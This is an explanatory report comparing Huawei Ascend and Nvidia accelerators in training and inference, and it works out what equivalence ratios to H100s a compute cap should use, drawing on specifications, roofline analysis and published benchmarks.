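# How Huawei Ascend and Nvidia accelerators compare in training and in inference, and what this means for a compute cap

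## What do training and inference demand of a chip, and how do Ascend and Nvidia parts compare on paper?

A compute cap is an agreed limit on how much AI computing capacity a state or a developer may hold or use. Most of that capacity is in accelerators, chips built for the matrix arithmetic of AI models. A cap that covers both the United States and China has to count the accelerators of Nvidia, the American market leader, and the quite different Ascend chips of the Chinese company Huawei, which calls them neural processing units (NPUs). A common method is to convert every stock of chips into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's best-known chip. This requires an equivalence ratio, the number of H100s that one Ascend chip counts for. If the ratio is too low, some of an Ascend holder's capacity goes uncounted, and if it is too high, capacity the holder doesn't have is counted against its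 limit. A single ratio is also accurate only if an Ascend chip is worth the same fraction of an H100 in every job, and the specifications alone give some reason to doubt that.

Nvidia and Huawei both sell newer chips now, but the evidence on how their chips compare comes largely from the generation that includes Nvidia's H100 and H800 and Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022. The H800 is a version for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips to comply with US export rules. Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019, using silicon made by the Taiwanese firm TSMC. The US Commerce Department cut off that supply in 2020, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that Huawei then needed at least two years to redesign the chip as the 910B and manufacture it in China. The 910C puts two compute dies (single pieces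 of silicon) into one package, the finished unit that goes onto the board. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 connects 384 of these packages through one fast network, and Huawei said in September 2026 that it had deployed over 1,000 of these machines.

### Training, prefill and decode

Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text through the model and measure how badly it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). A backward pass then works out, layer by layer, how much each of the model's parameters, or weights, contributed to the error. The backward pass requires about twice as much arithmetic, because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass leads to two in the backward pass, one for the layer's inputs and one for its weights. The chips add up these contributions across all copies of the model, and an optimizer uses the sums to update the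 weights before the next batch.

Arithmetic speed usually limits training, because a batch holds so many tokens that a chip can use each weight thousands of times after fetching it from memory. But memory capacity sets the minimum number of chips a run needs. For every weight, the common optimizer AdamW keeps a 32-bit copy and two running averages of its corrections, which at four bytes each take 12 bytes per parameter. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, that is 19.2 TB, enough to fill 240 H100s or 150 Ascend 910C packages before any text goes in. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute on training this model on CloudMatrix384, describes moving the optimizer's data out to the host computers' memory to make room. Once a model spans hundreds of chips, they also have to exchange results at every step. In the Shenzhen team's initial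 profile, communication took 52.2 percent of the device time.

Inference, which means running a finished model, has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chips process all the prompt's tokens together and produce the first token of the answer. They also store intermediate results for every token in the KV cache, so that the model need not process the prompt again. Because prefill handles the prompt's tokens together, it closely resembles the forward pass of training, and the chips' arithmetic speed limits how fast it runs, as it does in training.

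Decode produces the rest of the answer, one token at a time. For each new token, the chips must read the weights again, along with the conversation's KV cache, and they do little arithmetic per byte read. Decode speed is therefore limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. Operators ease this limit by decoding many users' requests together, so that one reading of the weights serves them all. But each request needs its own KV cache, so memory capacity limits how many fit. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Huawei's own account of the system, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran 128 requests at once per 910C package when prompt and answer totaled 2,048 tokens, but only 96 when they totaled 4,352.

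Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are the main source of communication between chips during inference. DeepSeek-R1, the model in Huawei's tests, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token, sending the token to 8 of 256 "experts" in each MoE layer. The experts sit on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to them and back at every MoE layer. Prefill and decode strain different parts of the hardware, so large operators give each phase its own pool of chips. Zuo and colleagues used 16 packages for one prefill unit and 160 for the decode unit.

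### The specifications

The table gives throughput in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s for the 16-bit formats BF16 and FP16, TOP/s for 8-bit integers). All figures are "dense" peaks. Nvidia also advertises "sparse" figures twice as high, which a chip can reach only if half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a fixed pattern.

| Chip | 16-bit peak | 8-bit peak | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Links to other chips |
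|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B (910B3 variant) | 295 | 590 | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 392 GB/s (outside estimate) |
| Ascend 910C, one die | 376 | 752 | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 7 Unified Bus links |
| Ascend 910C, package | 752 | 1,504 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 14 Unified Bus links |
| Nvidia H100 (SXM) | 989 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Nvidia H800 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s |

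The H100 row is the least controversial. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026), a study of robot-control models, lists the same peaks and memory figures, and the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) rounds the 16-bit peak to 990 TFLOPS. However, the H100 comes in more than one version. Large clusters use the SXM version. *AscendFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares a 910B3 with the plug-in PCIe card, which has a 16-bit peak of 756 TFLOPS and would be level with a 910C package. A cap that uses the H100 as its unit therefore has to specify the version. For the H800, Huawei's efficiency figures imply the same 8-bit peak as the H100. *SMC-AI* (2026), a physics simulation study, describes 80 GB GPUs with 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 400 GB/s links, which also fits the H800.

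The Ascend rows need more explanation because Huawei publishes little. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a proposal for metering computing power, Huawei has never released chip-level specifications for the 910B, so the paper uses a third-party estimate of about 400 TFLOP/s. You et al. derive 295 TFLOP/s from Huawei's software platform. Part of the gap is due to differences between variants of the chip. CSET found at least four 910B models in server documentation, ranging from 280 to 400 TFLOP/s, the weakest with half the memory and half the bandwidth of the others.

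Huawei's and Nvidia's advertised peaks count different hardware. Each Ascend core has a matrix unit, which does nearly all of an AI model's computation, and two smaller vector units. CSET reports that Huawei began including the vector units' operations in its advertised peak with the 910B. The 910B3's peak is 313 TFLOP/s with the vector units and 295 without them, a difference of 6 percent. Nvidia's figure of 989 TFLOP/s for the H100 covers only its matrix hardware, so 295 is the fairer number to compare with it.

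The same ambiguity affects the 910C, with sources putting its 16-bit peak anywhere from about 750 to 800 TFLOP/s. Zuo and colleagues give throughput both per package and per TFLOP/s, and dividing the first by the second gives an 8-bit peak of about 1,504 TFLOP/s. The H100 and the 910B3 both have a 16-bit peak half their 8-bit peak, and the same ratio would put the 910C at 752. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, lists 378.9 TFLOP/s per die, or 758 per package. Huawei advertises 300 PFLOP/s for a full 384-package machine, which is 781 TFLOP/s per package, and doubling the peak of the best 910B gives 800.

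The table uses 752 because Huawei's engineers evidently measured their efficiency against it, but this figure may slightly overstate the chip's performance. Their paper describes 24 matrix cores on each die. With that core count and the 1.8 GHz clock that CSET gives for two of the 910B models, CSET's formula, which includes the vector units, gives almost exactly 752 for two dies. If Huawei calculated the figure this way, which the paper does not say, the matrix units alone come to about 708.

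The figures in the last column are hard to compare because Nvidia's links run at full speed only among the GPUs of one server. Between servers, DeepSeek's H800 clusters use a 400 gigabit network, which gives each chip about 50 GB/s. On CloudMatrix384, all 384 packages share one network, and Huawei says less than 3 percent of bandwidth is lost between servers. With 256 participants, Zuo and colleagues measured 54 GB/s per die for sending tokens to experts and 103 GB/s for collecting the results, compared with 39 and 40 GB/s per H800. The Ascend chip therefore has less computing power but a better network for this kind of traffic, at least within the 384-package machine.

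### The roofline rule

A standard rule of thumb from performance engineering turns the arithmetic and bandwidth columns into a prediction. A chip can work no faster than its arithmetic units allow, and no faster than its memory can feed them:

throughput ≤ min(P, B × I)

P is the peak arithmetic rate, B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I is the number of operations a program performs per byte it fetches. As I increases, the limit rises in a straight line until I equals P divided by B, then stays flat, which is why the graph is called a "roofline". Bandwidth limits programs below that point, and the arithmetic rate limits those above it. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) calculates that the bend is at 214 operations per byte for the NVL version of the H100, using 835 TFLOP/s and 3.9 TB/s. For the chips in the table, it is at 295 (H100),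 235 (910C) and 184 (910B3).

A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and the chip does one multiplication and one addition with it for each token. So if a chip processes n tokens each time it reads the weights, I is roughly n. To keep its arithmetic units busy, an H100 needs about 295 tokens per reading and a 910C about 235. (In 8-bit formats the peak doubles and the bytes halve, so these token counts stay the same.) A training batch or a long prompt easily supplies that many tokens, but a chip decoding 96 requests on its own processes only 96 per reading, one for each request.

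Dividing the Ascend limits by the H100's gives the ratios to expect:

| | Arithmetic-limited work | Bandwidth-limited work |
|---|---|---|
| 910C package | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 910C die | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 910B3 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

Between 235 and 295 operations per byte, the 910C has reached its arithmetic limit but the H100 still gains speed, so the ratio of their speeds falls from the bandwidth ratio to the arithmetic ratio of 0.76. Using 708 or 800 as the 910C's peak instead of 752 would change the 0.76 to 0.72 or 0.81. The bandwidth ratio would not change, because the sources agree on the memory.

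On paper, a 910C package is worth about a quarter more, measured in H100s, when memory bandwidth is the limit than when arithmetic is. For the 910B3, the difference is about 60 percent. These differences come from the hardware and don't depend on software or on anyone's skill in using the chips. The 910C, for example, is slower than the H100 at arithmetic but has memory nearly as fast. A single H100 equivalence ratio for either chip will therefore be wrong for at least one of the two limits.

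The rule assumes that both chips get equally close to their limits. Huawei's tests of one important operation, the attention step of DeepSeek's models, suggest that they nearly do. A 910C die reached 65.4 percent of its peak arithmetic rate, compared with 66.7 percent for an H800, and 84.1 percent of its peak memory bandwidth, compared with 89.6 percent. Correcting for those gaps would lower the two predictions to about 0.75 and 0.90.

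The table's 0.76 ratio for arithmetic applies to prefill as well as training, and its 0.96 ratio for memory bandwidth only partly describes decode, because a large MoE system can pool tokens from many chips. In Huawei's decode unit, each of 320 dies handles up to 96 tokens at a time, and each token goes to eight experts. If the load is spread evenly over the unit's 288 expert copies, each copy receives up to about 850 tokens per step, well past the point where arithmetic replaces memory bandwidth as the limit for those layers. Pooling requires heavy traffic between dies, and it doesn't help with the KV cache, because each request has its own.

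The roofline rule therefore predicts that Huawei's chip will decode a model like DeepSeek-R1 at 0.76 to 0.96 times the H100's throughput. Huawei's measured throughput is about nine tenths of the published H100 figures in both decode and prefill. That is within the predicted range for decode but above the 0.76 predicted for prefill, so the difference in prefill must come from software, load or test conditions. The rule also does not account for communication between chips or for running out of memory, the two factors that most affect very large training runs.

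### From peak to delivered throughput

Peak throughput is what a chip could do according to its specification. Delivered throughput is the useful work it does on a real job, usually in tokens per second. For training, the usual link between them is Model FLOPs Utilization, or MFU:

MFU = (F × R) / (N × P)

F is the number of operations the model needs per token, forward and backward; R is the number of tokens per second for the whole run; N is the number of chips; and P is the peak speed of each. *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-written training software on H100s and Ascend chips, calculates F by counting each operation in the forward pass and multiplying the total by three to include the backward pass. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this gives 50.5 billion operations per token, close to the common estimate of six per parameter.

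Suppose an H100 trains that model at an MFU of 40 percent. It then gets through 0.40 × 989 trillion ÷ 50.5 billion, or about 7,830 tokens per second. A 910C package at the same MFU manages about 5,950, which is the 0.76 of the roofline table again. If the 910C reaches only 30 percent, it delivers about 4,470 tokens per second and is worth 0.57 of an H100. (The percentages are invented for the example.)

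An MFU figure depends on the peak throughput used as its denominator. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides Nvidia's figure of 360 PFLOP/s for a 72-GPU system by 72, then halves the result because Nvidia quoted the sparse peak. Without the halving, the reported MFU would be half the true value. The paper also trains partly in a 4-bit format but divides by the 16-bit peak, so its MFU measures how fast the run goes, not how busy the 4-bit hardware is. For Ascend chips, the peak may be taken as either 752 or 800 TFLOP/s, and a run with 40 percent MFU against the first has 37.6 percent against the second. Converting a reported MFU back to tokens per second therefore requires knowing which peak was used.

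The training ratio is the delivered throughput of one Ascend package divided by that of one H100-class chip when both train the same model. Put in terms of MFU:

training ratio = (Ascend peak ÷ H100 peak) × (Ascend MFU ÷ H100 MFU)

The inference ratio is the same quotient for running a finished model. MFU helps little here, at least in decode, where a chip can be running at its limit with most of its arithmetic units idle, so the comparison has to use tokens per second directly. It also has to hold more things fixed: the model, the length of the prompt and answer, and the delay users will accept. The delay matters a great deal because shortening it forces smaller batches. In Huawei's tests, cutting the permitted time per token from 50 to 15 milliseconds reduced decode throughput by more than 70 percent. Strictly, there are two inference ratios, one for prefill and one for decode, and an operator's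 overall ratio depends on its mix of the two.

The training and inference ratios describe how hardware and software perform at a given date. Negotiators choose the equivalence ratio, which can match both the training and inference ratios only if those two are equal.

### Dies and packages

Every ratio so far counts the 910C package as one chip, but papers differ in what they count as an NPU. Zuo and colleagues count packages, so their 384 NPUs contain 768 dies, and *SMC-AI* likewise describes an NPU with two dies and 128 GB of memory. *SLAI T-Rex*, which reports on the same CloudMatrix384 system, gives the memory of "each Ascend 910C NPU" as 64 GB, which is the memory of one die. Xue and colleagues also list 64 GB but label the column "per die".

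The habit of counting dies comes from the software. Huawei's serving system places a separate expert on each die and treats each die as its own participant in the network, so a list of devices in use is twice as long as a list of the packages in the racks. Either count is valid, but applying a per-die ratio to a count of packages, or the reverse, gives a result that is off by a factor of two.

A single CloudMatrix384 is 292 H100-equivalents by the arithmetic ratio, whether it is counted as 384 packages at 0.76 each or 768 dies at 0.38 each. An inspector who applies the package ratio to the 768 dies gets 584, and one who applies the die ratio to the 384 packages gets 146. Either mistake changes the count by a factor of two, for training and inference alike, which is far more than the difference between 0.76 and 0.96. The mistake doesn't affect MFU as long as the number of chips and the peak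 both refer to packages or both refer to dies. MFU is therefore a useful check on papers that report tokens per second "per NPU" without saying whether an NPU is a package or a die.

The confusion has probably misled careful analysts already. CSET noticed that documentation for the top 910C model first listed 50 cores and later 24, and inferred that Huawei had cut the chip back to the level of a 910B, perhaps because of manufacturing trouble. But Huawei's engineers describe 24 cores on each of two dies, so the later document may have described only one die.

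An Ascend chip's name does not always identify it. Zuo and colleagues call the 910C "Ascend 910", which was also the name of the 2019 chip. A paper by He and colleagues uses "Ascend 910" too, but one of its programs is set for 20 cores, which would suit a 910B. Huawei's first generation also included a "910 B", with a space, which is a different chip from the 910B. A cap that lists chips by name would be ambiguous in the same way, but adding each chip's number of compute dies and gigabytes of memory would remove most of the ambiguity.

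## How fast does the Ascend 910C run finished models compared with an H100?

The specifications suggest that a 910C package should run finished models at 76 to 96 percent of the speed of an H100. In early 2025, news sites reported that DeepSeek had found the 910C to deliver 60 percent of the H100's inference performance, the first such figure to be widely publicized. Huawei later published much more detailed results that put it close to 90 percent. Neither figure comes from a documented side-by-side test of the two chips. Under a compute cap, the same stock of 910Cs would count as about 50 percent more compute using Huawei's figure than using the one attributed to DeepSeek.

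### The 60 percent claim

The claim started with a post on X and an article on AGIHunt, an account on the Chinese messaging app WeChat, both of which credited DeepSeek's developers. The Standard's *New Huawei chip challenges Nvidia*, a news report from Hong Kong, cites the AGIHunt article and gives the result as "up to 60 percent". TrendForce, a market research firm, also cites AGIHunt. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* omits "up to" and gives the result as 60 percent.

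It is also unclear who was speaking for DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware attributes some of the remarks to "DeepSeek's Yuchen Jin", but its article *Huawei adds DeepSeek-optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs* introduces Jin as an AI industry figure with an opinion on which chips Huawei's cloud uses. That would be an odd way to describe a DeepSeek employee, so Jin may have been passing on what DeepSeek's developers had told him.

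None of these articles names the model, number format, prompt length or delay allowed per token, or describes how the result was measured. They also don't specify whether "a 910C" meant a package or a die. Based on the specifications, a single die should manage 0.38 to 0.48 of an H100's performance, so to reach 0.60 it would have to use its hardware at least 25 percent more efficiently than the H100 does. A whole package would need only 63 to 79 percent of the H100's efficiency, which is believable for a new chip with immature software. Tom's Hardware also reported that hand-optimized code could raise the figure, so 60 percent was probably an early result for a package, before much tuning.

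By the end of April, the reported figure had risen without any new test. TrendForce (2025) relayed reports that the 910C reaches 60 to 70 percent of the H100's performance, and also gave its 16-bit peak as 320 TFLOP/s, about a third of the H100's. Its next paragraph cites Reuters as saying that the 910C matches the H100, so a reader of the article could take the ratio to be 0.32, 0.65 or 1.

### Huawei's tests on DeepSeek-R1

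Zuo and colleagues report tests that Huawei ran with SiliconFlow, a Chinese AI startup, on 256 packages of one CloudMatrix384. Six units handled prefill, and one larger unit handled decode. The tests used DeepSeek-R1 with 4,096-token prompts. In the main decode test, each user had to receive a new token every 50 milliseconds on average.

Huawei took the Nvidia figures in its comparison from other organizations and did not run any Nvidia chips itself. The H100 figures come from the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. For the H800, Huawei used two sets of figures that DeepSeek published, one of them averages from its live service and the other a "profile", a recording of a tuned run. The table gives tokens per second per chip and counts a 910C package as one chip.

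| Phase | 910C package | Nvidia baseline | Nvidia chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, as run | 5,655 | SGLang, H100 | 6,288 | 0.90 |
| Prefill, perfect balance | 6,688 | SGLang, H100, perfect balance | 7,417 | 0.90 |
| Prefill, perfect balance | 6,688 | DeepSeek profile, H800 | 7,839 | 0.85 |
| Prefill, as run | 5,655 | DeepSeek live service, H800 | 4,026 | 1.40 |
| Decode | 1,943 | SGLang, H100 | 2,172 | 0.89 |
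| Decode | 1,943 | DeepSeek profile, H800 | 2,325 | 0.84 |
| Decode | 1,943 | DeepSeek live service, H800 | 1,850 | 1.05 |

The "perfect balance" figures for the 910C and for SGLang are projections of how each system would perform if every expert in the MoE model received the same amount of work. In practice, some experts receive more tokens than others, and the chips that hold the less used ones have to wait. Both systems gain 18 percent in the projections, so the ratio between them stays at 0.90.

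The choice of row matters more for DeepSeek's profile. Zuo and colleagues compare the profile with their own perfect-balance projection because they suspect that DeepSeek's run also had nearly ideal balance. If that run had ordinary balance, the profile should be compared with 5,655 instead, and the prefill ratio falls from 0.85 to 0.72.

The two ratios above 1 compare Huawei test results with those of a live service, where traffic rises and falls and prompts vary in length. DeepSeek's live prefill throughput is only about half of what its own profile shows on the same type of chip, so the 1.40 ratio reflects serving conditions more than Ascend's performance. Ascend chips would also lose throughput in live service. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) models a fleet of 16,000 Ascend chips with a theoretical capacity of 6.9 trillion tokens a day, and expects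 it to process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion after downtime and uneven demand.

The decode ratio of 1.05 also compares requests of different lengths. DeepSeek's live service held an average of 4,989 tokens in the KV cache per request, compared with 4,096 in Huawei's test, and longer requests slow decode. In Huawei's measurements, doubling the prompt from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens cut decode throughput from 2,360 to 1,943 tokens per second. A linear extrapolation to 4,989 tokens gives about 1,760, which would lower the ratio to 0.95.

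The ratio ranges from 0.84 to 0.90 against the tuned baselines, leaving aside the doubt about DeepSeek's prefill profile. It is almost the same for prefill and decode, so on this evidence an operator's mix of long prompts and long answers would hardly change its overall inference ratio.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Huawei sells the chip and chose the model, operating point and baselines, which is a reason for caution. But the Nvidia figures also came from people who wanted good results. SGLang's developers were demonstrating their software, and DeepSeek had every reason to get the most out of its H800s. The table therefore roughly compares a well-tuned Ascend system with well-tuned Nvidia systems. That is close to the right comparison for a compute cap, which should count what a capable operator can get out of its chips.

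DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that, as Cunningham points out, the 910C doesn't natively support. Huawei therefore converted R1 to INT8, which uses 8-bit integers. FP8 values are closer together near zero, while integers are evenly spaced, so a few unusually large numbers can ruin the precision of an INT8 model. Huawei's engineers searched for a scaling factor for each block of numbers, applied transformations that spread out the extreme values, and kept the most sensitive operations in 16 or 32 bits.

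The conversion seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly. On 16 benchmarks, the INT8 model scored lower than DeepSeek's own online service on eleven and higher on five, and its largest loss was 0.7 points. INT8 and FP8 both take one byte per number, so neither chip had an advantage in memory traffic. The conversion mainly takes engineering time, and an operator of 910Cs has to repeat that work for each new FP8 model.

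The Ascend system's smaller batch, which Zuo and colleagues point out, doesn't excuse its lower throughput against the H800. It decoded 96 requests at a time per chip, while the Nvidia systems decoded 128. But it already took 49.4 milliseconds per token, and its limit was 50, so a larger batch would probably have broken the limit. DeepSeek's H800s handled 128 requests at about 50.2 milliseconds. They served more users at practically the same speed for each, so the ratio of 0.84 is a fair comparison. The H100 comparison favors Nvidia more, because SGLang took about 55.6 milliseconds per token. It would have needed a smaller batch to meet the 50-millisecond limit and would probably have delivered lower throughput, which would raise the ratio of 0.89 somewhat.

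Huawei's decode throughput also depends on multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding in which the system drafts one extra token at each step and checks it in the next. A correct guess yields two tokens in roughly the time of one step. Huawei assumed that 70 percent of guesses would be right, for an average of 1.7 tokens per step. At 50 percent, throughput would be about 1,715 tokens per second, and at 90 percent it would be 2,172, the same as the H100 figure. The success rate depends on what users ask for and hardly at all on the chip.

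SGLang's H100 result assumes the same 70 percent, so the error mostly cancels in that ratio, but it may not cancel in the H800 ratios. Huawei has since found a cleaner method, which Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) describe approvingly in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*. For DeepSeek-V4, Huawei published the time per decode step and left users to calculate speed from the number of tokens their own traffic yields per step.

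The largest uncertainty probably comes from comparing figures that different teams produced at different times. Serving software improves quickly, so these figures reflect differences in software as well as chips. Shan and colleagues tracked DeepSeek-V4 Pro on several chips after its release in April 2026. On Nvidia's B200, throughput per megawatt rose about 1.7 times by early June, at the same speed per user and on the same hardware. On AMD's MI355X, it rose more than a hundredfold in 26 days from a nearly unusable start. A gap of 10 to 16 percent between a 910C and an H100 is small compared with these changes. The R1 results make a ratio near 0.9 credible for well-tuned systems in 2025, but they can't show whether the true figure was 0.8 or 1.

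### Tokens per TFLOPS

Zuo and colleagues mainly emphasize another measure, throughput divided by the chip's 8-bit peak. The 910C scores higher on this measure, with 3.76 tokens per second per TFLOP/s in prefill against 3.18 for SGLang on the H100, and 1.29 against 1.10 in decode. Tom's Hardware then reported that, according to Huawei's paper, a cluster of 910Cs had outperformed both the H800 and the H100 in running R1.

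The 910C scores higher because the score divides tokens by the chip's peak 8-bit speed. The 910C delivers 0.90 times as many tokens as the H100, but its peak is only 0.76 times the H100's, so its score is 0.90 ÷ 0.76, or 1.18 times as high. The score is somewhat useful to an engineer tuning software for prefill, because arithmetic limits prefill and a high score means that the chip keeps its arithmetic units busy.

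This measure, which divides by peak compute, is misleading for decode because memory often limits decode speed. If Nvidia disabled a quarter of the H100's arithmetic units and memory were the only limit, the chip would still decode 2,172 tokens per second, but its score would rise from 1.10 to 1.46, well above Huawei's, even though the chip had become worse. Dividing by memory bandwidth makes more sense for this phase, and it reverses the ranking. The 910C decodes 607 tokens per second per TB/s, compared with 648 for the H100 and 694 for the H800 in DeepSeek's profile.

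A cap has no use for either quotient. It counts chips, so it needs the tokens that each chip delivers.

### Shorter delays

All the decode ratios so far are for a limit of about 50 milliseconds per token, or roughly 20 tokens per second per user. When Huawei tightened the limit to 30 milliseconds, the batch had to shrink from 96 requests per package to 24, and throughput fell from 1,943 tokens per second to 974. At 15 milliseconds, the batch was 8 and throughput was 538 tokens per second, which gave each user about 67.

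With only 8 requests per package, each expert processes about 70 tokens per step, too few to fully use the arithmetic units, so memory bandwidth limits speed. The roofline rule would then put the 910C at 0.96 of an H100, higher than at 50 milliseconds. But the rule leaves out fixed delays, such as the time to pass messages between chips, which take up a larger share of a shorter step. Zuo and colleagues give no Nvidia figure at 30 or 15 milliseconds, so their tests provide no ratio for fast service.

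How two chips compare can depend heavily on the operating point. In LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), a server of Nvidia H20s reaches 271 tokens per second for a single user, and the newer and far more powerful B300 reaches 383.7, only 1.42 times as many. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with much slower arithmetic than the H100 but fast memory, so it does best where memory is the limit. An Ascend chip with a similar imbalance could also compare much better at one delay than at another.

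### What an ordinary operator gets

The Huawei engineers who built the serving system for the R1 tests knew the chip's internals. Most operators have to rely on the public software. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, describes using that software at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, on a single machine with 16 Ascend 910 devices. Each device had 64 GB of memory, so they may have been 16 single-die chips or the 16 dies of eight 910C packages.

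Yu ran two models from the DeepSeek-V4-Flash family. Yu used one, an 8-bit text model, to grade the answers of twenty other language models, with tens of thousands of prompts for each. Yu tested the other, which combined the model with an image reader, on two benchmarks of questions about pictures. Both gave correct results only after twelve changes to the source code of the plugin that connects vLLM, a widely used serving program, to Ascend chips.

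Many of the defects appeared because Yu's setup combined features that the plugin's developers had apparently never tested together. The picture model was too large for eight devices, and one of its components could not be split more than eight ways, so Yu divided its layers into two stages on separate groups of devices. Huawei's reference setup for the text model uses one stage. With two stages, the software crashed in some places and silently corrupted the output in others.

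To get correct answers, Yu also switched off two features that speed up communication between chips, and ran the picture model without graph capture, which saves time by recording a sequence of operations and replaying it. Speculative decoding was so unstable that the safest setup left it out. Under sustained load, faults in the chips' low-level code occasionally crashed the service, so a separate program checked it every 30 seconds and restarted it if it had gone down. In Huawei's R1 tests, by contrast, speculative decoding and fast communication were among the main sources of speed.

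The text model's throughput peaked at about four concurrent request streams. With six or more, dozens of requests queued and total throughput fell. The four streams can't be compared directly with Huawei's 96 requests per package, because each stream must carry many requests at once if six can leave dozens waiting. This installation became overloaded early, but the result doesn't show how many users a 910C can serve.

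Yu blames the software for this low ceiling and contrasts it with Nvidia's. But no Nvidia machine ran the same jobs, so the study can't provide a ratio of inference speeds or show how much of the trouble was specific to Ascend. New models cause trouble on Nvidia chips too. Shan and colleagues found that TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own serving program, did not support DeepSeek-V4 Pro at release. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that produced the error message, and for more than a week the program could return corrupted output without warning. However, Nvidia users could have switched to the open-source programs vLLM or SGLang, which both ran the model on Nvidia chips from the first day.

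Yu also acknowledges that the study covers only one machine and one version line of the software, that the workloads were deliberately hard, and that the throughput figures are rough observations. Some of the defects have probably been fixed by now. SGLang's documentation includes a recipe for running V4-Flash on 16 cards from Huawei's A3 series, which is built on the 910C. The recipe separates prefill from decode and targets 50 milliseconds per token.

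Huawei's tests and Yu's experience are compatible. An expert team with the manufacturer's help can get about 90% of an H100's performance from a 910C package. A small team using public software may get much less, though nobody has measured how much less. The 90% figure matters more for a cap, because the developers a cap is meant to restrain can hire expert teams, and DeepSeek has worked directly with Huawei. However, using that figure will overstate the capacity of chips in universities and smaller companies.

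### Measurements from 2026

Nobody appears to have published an independent test that runs the same model on a 910C and an H100 with the best software for each. InferenceX, a public benchmark run by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, uses a similar method, but SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*, with data up to July 22, 2026, covers one AMD chip, four Nvidia Blackwell systems and no Ascend chips. In June, Shan and colleagues wrote that they had performance numbers for Huawei and planned to compare inference on its chips with the H200 and B200 under identical conditions. In October, SemiAnalysis followed with small-scale benchmarks of the Ascend 950PR.

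The 950PR belongs to the generation after the 910C. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes the Ascend 950 as Huawei's flagship for 2026, with two versions that use the same compute die. The 950PR is for prefill and has 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, while the 950DT suits decode and has 4 TB/s. Most of the 2026 evidence concerns this generation, which had better software support from the start. Shan and colleagues found that only Huawei's and Nvidia's software stacks ran DeepSeek-V4 properly on the day of its release. When R1 came out in early 2025, only Nvidia's had worked.

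The best data so far came from DeepSeek on December 1, 2026. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*, the company published figures from its live service for V4.1 Flash on the Ascend 950DT, alongside figures for an unnamed rival chip. With prompts averaging about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds on the Ascend system and 205 on the rival. Each Ascend card earned about 37 percent as much per hour as a rival card.

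A Deutsche Bank analysis, reported in World Journal's *德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%*, identifies the rival as a Blackwell system and puts the 950DT's decode throughput per card at about 42 percent of it. For prefill, TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* gives 26,030 tokens per second for the 950DT and 77,740 for the rival, a ratio of 33 percent. The 37 percent revenue figure falls between these because DeepSeek calculated both chips' revenue at the same prices, so it is in effect an average of the two ratios, weighted by what customers pay for each kind of token.

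These figures avoid several weaknesses of the R1 comparison. DeepSeek ran the same model on both chips, using a serving program that supports both, and it sells neither chip. It does have an interest in Huawei's success, since it depends on Huawei for part of its computing capacity. But it has published the Ascend code under an open license, as UDN's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* reports, so other operators of 950-series chips can test at least part of the result.

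The data cover only about two hours of traffic, and a live service doesn't necessarily keep both kinds of chip equally busy. If DeepSeek sent fewer requests to one group of chips during those hours, the ratio would shift even though the hardware had not changed. For decode, TecnoAndroid puts the 950DT at about 30 percent of Nvidia's GB200 when both give each user the same speed, while Deutsche Bank puts it at 42 percent. Both figures may be right if the 42 percent compares chips that were serving users at different speeds, but the published accounts don't make clear whether it does.

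Two estimates from the summer were slightly lower. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly told investors that 16,000 Huawei accelerators were equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia B-series chips, a ratio of 0.25 per chip. Cunningham modeled the 950DT's inference throughput from its specifications and estimated it at 0.30 to 0.34 times that of Nvidia's GB300, a later Blackwell chip than the GB200.

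None of these ratios can be applied to the 910C and the H100, because they compare different chips, but they allow a rough check of Huawei's claims. According to TecnoAndroid, the 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of a GB200, so a decode ratio of 0.42 means it delivers 84 percent of the speed its bandwidth would suggest, and a ratio of 0.30 means it delivers 60 percent. The same calculation gives 87 to 94 percent for the 910C in Huawei's R1 tests. Huawei's claims for the 910C therefore look believable, if a little favorable, against the higher of the two 2026 figures, but generous against the lower one.

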